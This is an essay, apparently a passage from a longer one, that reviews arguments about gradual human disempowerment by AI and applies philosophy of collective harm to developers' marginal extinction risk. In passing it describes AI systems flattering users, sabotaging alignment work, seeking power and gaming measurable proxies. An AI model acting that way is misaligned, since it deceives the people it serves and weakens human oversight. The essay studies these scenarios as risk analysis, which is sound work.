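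*A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) traces the idea to Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). The first half of that post describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. For example, reported crimes are easier to count than actual crimes, so an AI system assigned to reduce reported crime might discourage victims from going to the police. As such systems take over more decisions, human reasoning can no longer compete with them. The second half of the post describes a sudden breakdown, which is closer to the decisive account.

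In Christiano's slow catastrophe, AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every system did what its operator wanted.

### The six claims

AI researchers usually call a system "aligned" if it reliably does what its developers or users want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to whole institutions, so that an economy is aligned with people to the extent that it produces what they want. Their argument has six claims:

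1. Governments, markets and other large institutions are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep them aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't operate without human labour and thought.
3. If institutions needed less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence would weaken, and the results could drift away from what people want.
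4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI systems may be better than people at earning those rewards.
5. Misalignment in one institution can make it worse in others. A rich company, for instance, can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If this went far enough, people would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might even be unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

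The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that wants to starve a rebellious province needs officials to draw up the orders and soldiers to enforce them, and some of them will refuse. Nobody designed this need for their cooperation as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because every state so far has needed officials and soldiers.

### How competition removes the need for people

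Most people's economic influence comes from their wages. Companies pay them because they need their work, and then compete to sell them things. If AI could do the work more cheaply, a company that kept its staff would lose customers to one that didn't. Managers would face the same pressure, since a committee might take a week over a decision that an AI system could make in seconds. Even an owner who wants to keep people in charge may be unable to afford to.

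Handing decisions to AI often improves them. Collins has previously argued for doing this more, and cites a large body of research since 1954 showing that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields. He wants society to have those benefits, but fears that competition between companies and between states could eventually leave people with no part in decisions.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue need taxes from their citizens less, and are often less responsive to what citizens want. A government that relied on taxes from automated companies might behave similarly, and it could also automate its police. Norway has remained a healthy democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and its government still needed Norwegians to run the country.

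David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that AI could endanger democracy. Citizens who could no longer contribute to the economy would have to rely on activism to get a share of what AI produced. A government facing millions of unemployed, full-time activists might then be at a disadvantage against governments that restricted civil liberties.

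Cultures have needed people to keep them going, so one that persuaded its members to stop working or eating would not have lasted long. Once the economy no longer needs human labour, an ideology that harms people could flourish without ruining the society that spreads it. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks this is a great point, though he is sceptical of much of the case. AI systems might also produce most of what people read and watch.

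Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another serving people, given that all three start out doing so reasonably well. The fifth claim alone doesn't answer this, because connections between institutions can spread improvements as easily as damage. Something must also push the institutions in the wrong direction, and in this argument it is mainly competition. David Krueger, another co-author, is most worried about the effect on culture. If people come to believe that it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, they may not want the laws that would protect them.

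### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people have a shrinking share of influence over society, though they may be much richer than they are today. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even what they need for themselves. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this state to "cattle in an industrial farm".

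A group can grow much richer and still lose most of its share of total wealth. As a made-up example, suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One keeps people in charge of its businesses and grows its wealth by 20% a year, while the other lets AI run everything and grows its wealth by 25%. After 50 years the first group is about 9,000 times richer, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from a half to about 11%. After a century its share is below 2%, even though nobody in the group has become poorer.

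It is debatable whether relative disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as one only if people have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Automation alone therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does a society whose members leave nearly everything to AI but could change the arrangement if they disliked the results. Even if influence declined a little each year, the means of restoring it might disappear at a particular point of no return.

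*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further in separating control over AI from control over the future, and offers a framework for how humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Similarly, most car owners can't repair an engine, but they still decide where to drive. This comparison is reassuring only as long as the systems people rely on do what people want, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that an automated economy would keep doing so.

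### Would aligned AI solve the problem?

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that gradual disempowerment would be an existential problem if developers could reliably align each AI system with its user at little extra cost. People could ask their AI systems what would happen under a proposed way of running a company or a country, and they would choose something else if the answer was that everyone would lose power. Greenblatt expects at least some people to stay in control because even selfish shareholders, directors and politicians would want to keep their own power.

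Kulveit thinks this overestimates how much control powerful people have even now. A chief executive or prime minister has to serve the organisation's interests to stay in the job, and often comes to believe in them. In a comment on Davidson's post, he gives the example of British customs duties. Medieval kings had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the present king has almost no influence over what the taxes are or how the money is spent.

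If an AI system works for an institution, it matters whom the system is aligned with. Kulveit expects that if the US government's systems were loyal to the government as a whole, officials would end up approving decisions they no longer really made. If the systems were loyal to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects that both the state and its citizens would fight that.

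Davidson asks why the people at the top wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals. This is a hard question for Kulveit, because a minister with an honest and very capable adviser would be much better informed than any medieval king. But even a minister who knew exactly what was happening might be unable to stop it alone.

Duvenaud replies with an example of that kind of collective problem, in which neighbouring states in an arms race each have AI diplomats that serve them faithfully. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might devise threats and binding commitments so sophisticated that they rule out a settlement. He thinks the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter, and he isn't certain which.

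Krueger offers a simpler model. Two groups of people and AI systems compete, and only the one with more power at the end of a week survives. One group tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The other does the same, but insists that people must stay in charge. Krueger predicts that the first group will survive, but that its people will no longer be in power.

Greenblatt answers that the second group's AI could pursue power just as effectively and consult people only about how to use that power in the long run. Keeping those people alive would take a tiny fraction of the group's resources. He also considers a case where alignment still needs work. Suppose the careful group is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. If it doesn't delay, it wins half the time. If it spends a month on alignment, it wins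 only if it started more than a month ahead, so its chance of winning falls to one in three. If that month's work has a 50% chance of success, the group has a one-in-six chance of winning with AI that it can control.

A fall from one in two to one in six is serious, but in Greenblatt's example alignment sets the group back only once. Krueger expects the setbacks to continue. He thinks that even if developers learned how to align AI, checking that they had succeeded would remain very expensive, and groups willing to skip the checks would keep gaining an advantage.

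In the growth example above, the group that kept people in charge dwindled because it grew more slowly every year. If it had instead given up a tenth of its wealth once, at the start, and then grown as fast as the other group, it would have kept 47% of the total indefinitely. Neither side has a good estimate of the continuing cost, which would depend on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

### Who would still have power?

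Davidson's economic objection is that people can have an income without wages. They would still own companies and machines, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving the systems nothing to save. Governments could tax any earnings above that cost.

Duvenaud replies that such incomes would be less secure. Someone who loses their savings can still live on wages, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. He also points out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic in 2025, so they couldn't share directly in some of the largest gains from AI. Another commenter objects that these investment rules would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. That seems right, so the example is better evidence of growing inequality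 among people than of a transfer of wealth to machines.

Davidson similarly thinks that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

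Permanent rule by a few hundred owners and officials would still leave almost everyone without power, and could be an existential catastrophe for the same reason as Ord's worldwide dictatorship. Davidson also accepts that power could become this concentrated without anyone trying to seize it, if elites let markets and culture take their course. His objection is strong against the claim that all people would lose power, but much weaker against the claim that a slow process could permanently disempower most of them.

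### Would there be time to respond?

A gradual loss of control should at least give people time to act. Davidson argues that people could watch gradual disempowerment happening, learn how it works and use AI to help reverse it. With a takeover or an AI-assisted coup, the danger may not be obvious until it is too late, and powerful opponents would resist attempts at prevention. He concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

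He also questions whether AI would stay partly aligned for long enough. During the years this process would take, millions of AI systems could work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were aligned enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next, and the problem might soon disappear. If they deliberately sabotaged the work, the main danger would be the familiar one of AI seeking power.

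Kulveit describes the same years differently in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches* (2025). Before anyone has a superhuman adviser, weaker AI systems will have changed the companies and governments that build it, and those organisations will decide whose interests the adviser serves. Expecting an adviser that is loyal to you personally means assuming that individuals have somehow gained much of the power that large organisations hold today.

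People might also understand the danger and carry on. Krueger imagines a leader accepting a deal in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI can do as it likes with his domain. Each deal would put pressure on other leaders to accept one, because they would need power in the short term to have any influence later. Climate change is a discouraging precedent, as global emissions have risen a great deal since an international panel of scientists issued its first major assessment in 1990.

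Davidson doubts this view but makes the best case he can for it. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop offering systems that tell unwelcome truths. More people come to believe that AI should succeed humanity, partly because that belief justifies what they are already doing. Those who disagree sound as if they are attacking everyone else, and few people listen.

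He found this "more convincing than I expected", but still unlikely. Companies' own employees would want truthful AI, and systems that have to be honest whenever someone can check their answers might also be honest when no one can. But the story shows a weakness in his argument for waiting, because extra years help only if people use them while they can still change course, and in this story they gradually stop wanting to.

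### Would people resist?

Jedlička finds it implausible that people would quietly accept any of this. His complaint about one-sided feedback applies to Kulveit and colleagues as much as to Kasirzadeh. He says Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only in passing and assume that AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

Jedlička can draw on many historical counterexamples in which workers resisted new technology. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He imagines societies dividing into "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology,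 and radicals who have lost their jobs or their independence to it.

People could even react before superintelligence exists. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval in which people expect superintelligence and respond so strongly that they redirect or prevent its development. Forecasts of disempowerment could then help people avoid it.

These examples are stronger evidence that people fight back than that they win. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived, and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power, perhaps permanently.

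Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues seem to have published a reply, but the second of the six claims suggests one. The Hollywood strike put pressure on studios because they needed writers. If AI could have written the scripts, the studios could have held out much longer. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, extends this reasoning. As *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises Sahoo's argument, people's inefficiency leads them to delegate more to AI, their abilities then decline, and resistance becomes steadily harder.

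Older research on automation makes the decline in ability believable. In a 1983 paper on operators who supervise automated equipment, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that when machines handle all the routine work, operators get less practice for the emergencies in which they have to take over.

This reply is convincing about the later stages but much less so about the early ones, when employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. People could use that period to pass laws or build institutions that protect them later. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the opposite concern to Jedlička's, questioning whether today's institutions are responsive enough to correct themselves in the way that Kulveit and colleagues' framework requires. If they aren't, the early period may give people less opportunity to protect themselves than it seems to.

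Resistance could also backfire. If Kulveit is right that Americans would fight to stop a president from personally controlling the government's AI, they might succeed and leave it loyal to an institution that nobody really controls. But a commenter on Davidson's post cited British history against him, arguing that kings didn't lose their power smoothly and subtly, because Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and others later overthrew James II. If people gave up power to AI only after similar violence, the result would look more like a conventional takeover.

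Jedlička's other objection is that countries differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while China's Communist Party can control both the technology and public discussion of it. He therefore doubts that the same gradual process would disempower people everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition between states would force the cautious ones to catch up, but this again depends on how much of a continuing disadvantage it is to keep people in charge. If the disadvantage were large, a cautious country would have to change its policy or lose most of its influence. With a small disadvantage, it could keep its policy indefinitely, and its citizens would still have power even if people elsewhere had lost theirs.

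## Do tiny contributions count when harm depends on thresholds or buffers?

People can do serious harm together even when each of them seems to make no difference. The standard examples come from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Julia Nefsky's version, from *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* (2015), ten thousand men lie in a desert with agonising thirst, and ten thousand people nearby have a pint of water each. The people with water can pour their pints into a cart, which will distribute the water equally among the men. If everyone does this, each man gets a pint. But one person's pint gives each man only one extra drop, and nobody can feel the difference.

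In Parfit's other example, a thousand torturers each press a button once, and each press very slightly raises the electric current running through the victims. After a thousand presses the victims are in agony, but they can't feel the difference made by any single press. Each torturer can therefore say that nobody would have felt any better if he had not pressed his button.

Parfit argued against dividing the total harm among the thousand torturers and blaming each for a thousandth of it. Suppose four people can save 25 lives together, and a fifth joins them when she could have saved someone else's life instead. If each of the five gets credit for five lives, the fifth seems to have done well by joining. But the four would have saved all 25 without her, so she should have saved the other person.

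Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. This plausibly explains why two snipers both act wrongly when they shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. But it is hard to say which acts belong to the set. As Nefsky points out, a torturer whose button press makes no difference can ask why it should count as one of the acts that did the harm. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) reports a related criticism. Parfit needs to identify the set of acts that would do the least harm, but if adding or removing one press never matters, nothing determines exactly which presses to leave out.

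### A small chance of a large effect

The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends a simpler answer on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. He thinks the acts in such cases either make a difference or might make one.

Kagan's main example is buying a chicken from a supermarket. The butcher waits until he has sold about 25 chickens, then orders another crate of 25. Most purchases therefore change nothing, but an occasional one, which Kagan calls a triggering case, prompts an order for 25 more. A shopper who has no idea how many chickens the butcher has sold faces a 1-in-25 chance of causing the farm to raise 25 more. The expected effect, which is the sum of each possible effect multiplied by its probability, is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken.

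The expected effect doesn't depend on the threshold being 25. If every T-th purchase triggers an order for T more chickens, the expected effect of one purchase is 1/T × T, or one chicken, so a shopper doesn't need to know T. Kagan assumes that a chicken suffers more on a factory farm than a shopper gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal, so he concludes that the shopper shouldn't buy it.

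He then corrects a detail about which buyers make a difference. If 67 people buy chickens in one day, the 50th buyer doesn't change the order, because if she had walked past, the next buyer would have triggered the second crate instead. The butcher orders two crates whether 66 or 67 chickens are sold. If exactly 75 people buy chickens, however, the butcher would have ordered 25 fewer had any one of them stayed away. A purchase therefore makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Without further information, the chance of that is 1 in 25, so the expected effect of a purchase is still one chicken.

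Kagan allows for an exception, in which the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption phone a shopper and prove that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day and that the butcher orders in multiples of 25. A 67th purchase would certainly not change the order, so its expected harm is zero. Kagan accepts this result but says that such phone calls don't happen. Much of the later debate is about whether ordinary people know enough to be in a similar position without the call.

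### Why one act may matter less than the average

Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that tiny contributions often do count. He imagines Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 every month for years. The shirts are so cheap to make that he always prints 20,000, and a neighbour burns the leftovers in a stove. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month.

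In this example, crossing a precise threshold would add 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to have an expected effect of one shirt, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy shirts this month would have to be 1 in 5,000. Judging by the sales record, the chance is far smaller. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with about 95% of months between 14,000 and 16,000, the chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of one purchase is less than a ten-millionth of a shirt.

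Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops and wholesalers sell out-of-date meat to dog-food makers, and ranchers who expect lower profits may feed their cattle less instead of raising fewer. He says these buffers needn't be large as long as they are reliable. Similarly, one vote is very unlikely to decide an election if everyone knows one candidate has a solid lead, even of only a few percentage points.

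Budolfson's argument is compatible with thresholds, but it requires evidence about the distance between the present total and the next threshold. Dividing the total effect by the number of people ignores that evidence, and Budolfson thinks this is Kagan's mistake. He also claims that switching off the lights at home has almost no expected effect on how much electricity power stations produce. This is less convincing, because operators must constantly balance supply and demand, so a small saving may gradually reduce the fuel they burn without crossing any large threshold.

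The T-shirt example also depends on a footnote, where Budolfson specifies that the thin paper disintegrates after a month, so no stock carries over. If the shirts lasted, each sale would leave Richard with one fewer for the future and bring his next print run slightly closer. After enough years, nobody could predict his total sales to within 5,000, and Kagan's arithmetic would apply again. A buffer that refills every month can make a single purchase almost irrelevant, but a buffer that never refills, like the banks' shrinking cash reserves, is much less reassuring.

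### How much does a person have to know?

Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020), thinks Budolfson exaggerates how often buffers make an act harmless. Buffers help determine where thresholds are, usually by spacing them further apart, but don't remove them. If a freezer leads a butcher to order a thousand chickens at a time instead of 25, one shopper is less likely to trigger an order, but the order is proportionally larger, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

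Budolfson replies that the size of the effect doesn't always grow enough to make up for the lower probability. A purchase that raised the price of cattle by a cent would hardly change how many calves a rancher breeds. Hedden answers that this may be true this year but not in the long run. Lower profits leave a rancher with less to invest next year, and may persuade someone else to raise sheep or never to start ranching. A consequentialist has to include the tiny chance that one purchase makes such a difference.

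Hedden also replies that shoppers know much less than Richard's customers. To discount a purchase, a shopper would need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how many other people will buy chickens. Knowing that the supply chain contains buffers isn't enough. Hedden doesn't think even industry experts could locate the thresholds, particularly if they have to consider how many chickens farmers will raise over the long run.

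Ignorance doesn't make an act more harmful. In Kagan's shop, a phone call revealing the day's total would have a 24-in-25 chance of showing that a purchase is harmless and a 1-in-25 chance of showing that it leads to the deaths of 25 chickens. The average is one chicken, the same as the shopper's estimate before the call. Information usually lowers an act's expected effect, because most people aren't at a threshold, but greatly raises it for those who are.

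A person could have good reason to discount an act without knowing any of the numbers, as Hedden acknowledges in a footnote. A customer would need to know only that Richard plans his printing so that sales never come close to the threshold, whatever the two numbers are. Hedden doubts that this happens in farming, where many producers act independently and nobody controls the total. But where someone does manage the gap, as an engineer does when setting a weight limit for a bridge, people can reasonably rely on the buffer without knowing the threshold, as long as they know that the manager is competent and still paying attention.

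Other people's behaviour also has to be predictable. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in a blog post, *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), that someone thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons should expect that others may be thinking the same, and can't be confident how many will do it. Even a small doubt of this kind can matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Richard's T-shirts have suddenly become fashionable, in which case this month's sales are equally likely to be any number from 15,000 to 20,000. The chance of exactly 18,000 other sales is now about 1 in 500,000, and the expected effect of one purchase is about a hundredth of a shirt, which is still far below one but more than 100,000 times the earlier figure.

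An act could also be wrong even if its expected effect is below the average. Hedden finds it plausible that a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure a hundred people get from eating chicken. If so, buying a chicken is wrong even if it raises the expected number of chickens that suffer by only slightly more than a hundredth.

In *When is inefficacy objectionable*, Chappell adds that a buffer which excuses one person may excuse a whole group. If 500 of Richard's customers stopped buying shirts, he would still print 20,000, so their boycott would be as pointless as a boycott by one. What each should do then doesn't conflict with what they should do together. This helps Budolfson's opponents, because he was supposed to have found cases where consequentialists must approve of each act but condemn the combined result. But whether the buffer excuses a group depends on the group's size. If 4,000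 extra people each bought a shirt, they could easily take sales past 18,000 in a month when none of them expected to make a difference.

### What if there is no sharp threshold?

Kagan and Budolfson disagree about how likely one act is to cross a threshold, but Nefsky doubts that there is always a threshold to cross. Kagan describes a village whose fish population collapses when people take one fish too many. In her 2011 reply, which Chappell quotes in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), Nefsky suggests that there may be no sharp boundary between a population that can replenish itself and one that can't. The case would then resemble the sorites paradox, in which taking one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but taking thousands does.

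Chappell answers that only the word "healthy" is vague. Each missing fish could make the population slightly less able to recover, so the harm would come in degrees even though nobody could say exactly when the population stopped being healthy. This seems right about fish, which have a definite number of offspring whether or not people call the population healthy. It is less obviously right about fairness, which a commenter raises. If two villages share millions of gallons of water and one gets an extra drop, it is hard to believe the division has become even slightly unfair.

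Nefsky also describes a machine that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Near one kilovolt, a change in temperature might make the reading jump, so it would be a mistake to credit the last tiny increase. Chappell agrees, but replies that at the same temperature there must have been some lowest voltage at which the reading would still have jumped, so one of the earlier increases made the difference. Nobody would know which one, but Kagan's argument doesn't require knowing that.

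Pain is a harder case because it is a feeling, and victims can't feel the effect of one press. Kagan imagines asking a victim "are you in pain?" at every level of current. The answer is "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so it must change somewhere, if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one. He concludes that at least one press changes how the victim feels. Hedden thinks this relies too heavily on what victims say. The current might damage tissue and affect a victim's answers without changing their pain.

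Hedden's own argument relies on transitivity, not on anyone's answers. If Ann is exactly as tall as Beth, and Beth is exactly as tall as Carol, then Ann is exactly as tall as Carol. He thinks the same is true of "exactly as painful as" and "exactly as good as". If each press left the victim in exactly as much pain as before, the pain after a thousand presses would be exactly the same as the pain after none. It obviously isn't, so at least one press must have changed the pain.

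The victim may be unable to detect that change, just as a thermometer may be unable to detect a real difference in temperature between two cups of tea. Hedden also considers an animal that feels pain but can't compare one pain with another. It would be absurd to say that severe pain is no worse for the animal than mild pain just because the animal can't tell which is which.

Spiekermann disagrees. People often can't distinguish neighbouring colour patches in a long series, though they easily distinguish the first from the last. He thinks "is experienced as equally harmful" could work the same way, so that no single press increases the harm people experience but all the presses together do. The dispute therefore depends on whether a difference in pain has to be noticeable to matter. Hedden's animal example is a good reason to think it doesn't. Anyone who still thinks it does needs another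 explanation of why the torturers are acting wrongly. Spiekermann tentatively suggests that an act can be wrong because of what it could cause together with other acts that people might perform.

### When neither outcome is better

Hedden acknowledges that his argument shows only that some press leaves things not exactly as good as before, which doesn't mean it makes them worse. Suppose someone is choosing between a job in philosophy and a job in journalism, and neither seems better. An extra $100 for the philosophy job usually wouldn't settle the choice, as it would if the two jobs were equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

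Hedden imagines a torture machine on which each press makes the pain slightly more intense but also switches it between burning and throbbing. Slightly stronger burning may be on a par with slightly weaker throbbing, in which case no single press makes things worse. Yet a thousand presses take the victim from almost no pain to agony.

Hedden thinks climate change could be a real example of this. A small amount of extra carbon dioxide might make some people more comfortable and others less, and give some animals more food and others less. If there is no precise way to weigh these effects against one another, the result may be on a par with what would have happened otherwise, even though everyone's emissions together would do great harm.

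Kagan's reasoning doesn't cover such a case, because no single press has even a small chance of making things worse. Hedden thinks a consequentialist can still condemn pressing the button using a rule called Prospectism. Under this rule, people consider every consistent way of filling in the missing comparisons, and an act is permissible only if, on at least one of them, no alternative has a higher expected value.

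Suppose, for example, that you and three other people each have a button, and it is equally likely that none, one, two or all three of the others will press theirs. If you don't press yours, the total number of presses is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If you do, it is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The chances of 1, 2 and 3 are the same either way, so pressing only replaces a one-in-four chance of no presses with a one-in-four chance of four. Four presses are definitely worse than none, so pressing has a lower expected value however the other totals compare.

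With n people, pressing replaces a 1-in-n chance of the best outcome with a 1-in-n chance of the worst. The expected harm is therefore 1/n of the difference between the two outcomes. Parfit refused to assign this share by simple division, but here it follows from uncertainty about what the others will do.

The calculation still works if you have partial knowledge of how many other torturers will press. If you knew that between 700 and 800 of them would, with every number in that range equally likely, pressing would replace a chance of 700 total presses with an equal chance of 801. But if some numbers were more likely than others, the middle outcomes would no longer cancel exactly, and Hedden says the verdict would depend on the details. If you knew exactly how many others would press, Prospectism would permit you to press too.

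Prospectism is also controversial, because it sometimes forbids an act that a person knows won't make the outcome worse. Miriam Schoenfield defends a rival principle that nobody has to choose one option over another if they are certain that neither will produce more value. Her principle would allow each torturer to press. Hedden doesn't try to settle this, so his conclusion about parity is only that consequentialists can condemn these acts if Prospectism, or something close to it, is correct.

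### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks philosophers have asked too much of individual acts, because an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. One example is someone voting for Hillary Clinton who thinks of her vote as progress towards a Clinton victory. If a friend tells her that one vote won't change the result, she may start talking about duty or self-expression instead. Nefsky thinks the voter's original view was right.

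Helping still requires more than good intentions. Nefsky imagines a group pushing a car uphill with a man called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old. His pushing doesn't move the car any faster or make the work easier for anyone else. It would be odd to say he should push because that is his fair share of the work. She makes the same objection to the claim that adding a pint to the cart shows solidarity with the other donors. Wearing a T-shirt in support of the project would also show solidarity without sending any water to the desert.

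*How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) proposes a test for whether a small contribution can help. Adding a pint of water to a cart for thirsty men can help if, at the time, it is still possible that the men will go on suffering partly because too few people added water. If the cart already holds all the water the men could need, another pint is superfluous. The same test applies to harm. A torturer can help to cause the victims' agony if it is still possible that the victims will escape it because too few torturers press their buttons.

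Nefsky's test gives sensible results in some cases with buffers. If Richard is certain to sell fewer than 18,000 shirts, a customer can't be helping to cause a larger print run, because there won't be one. If a larger run is still an open possibility, the customer may be helping to cause it even with no chance of buying the decisive shirt. Applying the test therefore requires less precise knowledge than Kagan's or Budolfson's approach, but we still need to know whether the outcome is open.

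In *What is the point of helping?*, James Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in some cases, so people may have no reason to help in her sense. He also argues that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it isn't the one she identifies.

Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, raise a more practical problem. People have limited time, so they need to know how strong their reasons to help are, as well as whether they have any. Someone with a free evening could help to organise a union or argue with strangers on social media. Both might count as contributing to social change, but organising is much more likely to achieve something. Nye and his co-authors think that the strength of a reason to help should be proportional to the expected benefit.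 If Nefsky accepted that, her account would often give the same advice as Kagan's. If she didn't, she would need another way to explain why a very small contribution to an unlikely success matters less than a large contribution to a likely one.

### When someone else would do it anyway

Nikhil Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, describes a kind of case that Kagan's arithmetic can't solve. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, another chemist is certain to take the job and do equivalent work. George's work could have a very large effect, and there is no vagueness about whether someone crosses the threshold. But the expected difference he makes by accepting is zero, because the other chemist would otherwise do the work.

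Replacement can also be partial. If there were a 90% chance that an equally capable chemist would take the job, and otherwise nobody would, George's expected contribution would be a tenth of the harm the work does. Venkatesh gives a similar example from climate policy. Where companies trade a fixed number of permits to pollute, one company's cuts free up permits for another, so a household that reduces its emissions by a tonne may reduce the world's by less than a tonne. The reduction is unlikely to be zero, though, because not all emissions need permits.

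### What a developer would have to know

Kagan's argument would apply to an AI developer only if the developer knew that its next model could help take the world across a threshold and had no good evidence that the threshold was far away. To defend itself with Budolfson's argument, the developer would need evidence of how much slack remains, how quickly other developers are using it up and whether it refills. It wouldn't need to know exactly where the threshold is if it had good reason to trust whoever was keeping the total well below it. Richard's customers can rely on years of sales figures, but developers have no comparable record for an existential catastrophe. If a model's benefits and harms were too different to weigh precisely, so that releasing it left the world on a par with not releasing it, the developer could apply Hedden's reasoning only if it had some idea of how many similar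 releases others would make. On Nefsky's account, it would have to know whether enough developers holding back could still prevent the catastrophe. A developer that compared itself to George would need to know that a rival would release an equally dangerous model just as soon.

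## If the catastrophe is decisive, is one developer's step all-or-nothing?

Vredenburgh observes that a decisive risk can also build up. As in the revolver example, the outcome is all-or-nothing, but each time a developer chooses to build or release a slightly more advanced system, it adds a little to the total probability of extinction.

Unlike the cartridges, developers differ in how much risk they add. One more developer may add a lot or almost none, depending heavily on what the others are doing.

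### When several developers could each cause the catastrophe

Suppose several developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, because it can prevent or defeat all later ones. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that this first system is misaligned, in which case everyone dies. If n developers try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in building a superintelligence is 1 − 0.2^n, so the probability that everyone dies is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2^n).

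The risk is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.28% with three. The third developer is as dangerous as the first, but it adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk, whereas the first adds 72.

The third developer adds so little because there is already a 96% chance that at least one of the other two will reach the deadly level. The catastrophe is almost, but not completely, overdetermined. Each of the three can truthfully claim to add only 2.88 percentage points of risk, given that the other two go ahead. Yet if all three stopped, the probability of catastrophe would fall by 89.28 points, about 80 more than the sum of their marginal risks. Whether developers may morally leave this difference out of their risk estimates is a separate question.

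Overdetermination matters much less when each developer is unlikely to reach the deadly level. If that chance were 10% instead of 80%, the first developer would add 9 percentage points to the risk and the third about 7.3. A developer can therefore use this excuse only if it believes that catastrophe is very likely without it. If it thinks that it and each of its rivals pose a risk of a few per cent, it can't claim that its own share makes no difference.

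The excuse also depends on whether the developers would fail for the same reasons. If ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.56%, and each developer adds about 0.91 percentage points, nearly its full 1%. If all ten instead use the same method, which has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, then either all ten systems are deadly or none is. The total risk is then only 1%, and no developer adds to it if the other nine continue.

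Real developers probably fall between these extremes, since they use similar methods but don't build identical systems. Perhaps there is a 10% chance that the shared method is unsafe, and if it is, each developer separately has a 10% chance of causing disaster. Each developer still has a 1% risk of causing disaster, but the total risk is now about 6.5%, and each developer adds about 0.39 points. Sharing a method has more than halved the risk each developer adds, but that risk is still far from zero.

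Even if every developer's systems share the same flaw, one developer may affect when the catastrophe happens. If the leading developer held back for a year, and its rivals needed that year to catch up, somebody might find the flaw in the meantime. The marginal risk of going ahead is therefore zero only if the delay would be useless.

### When only the most capable system matters

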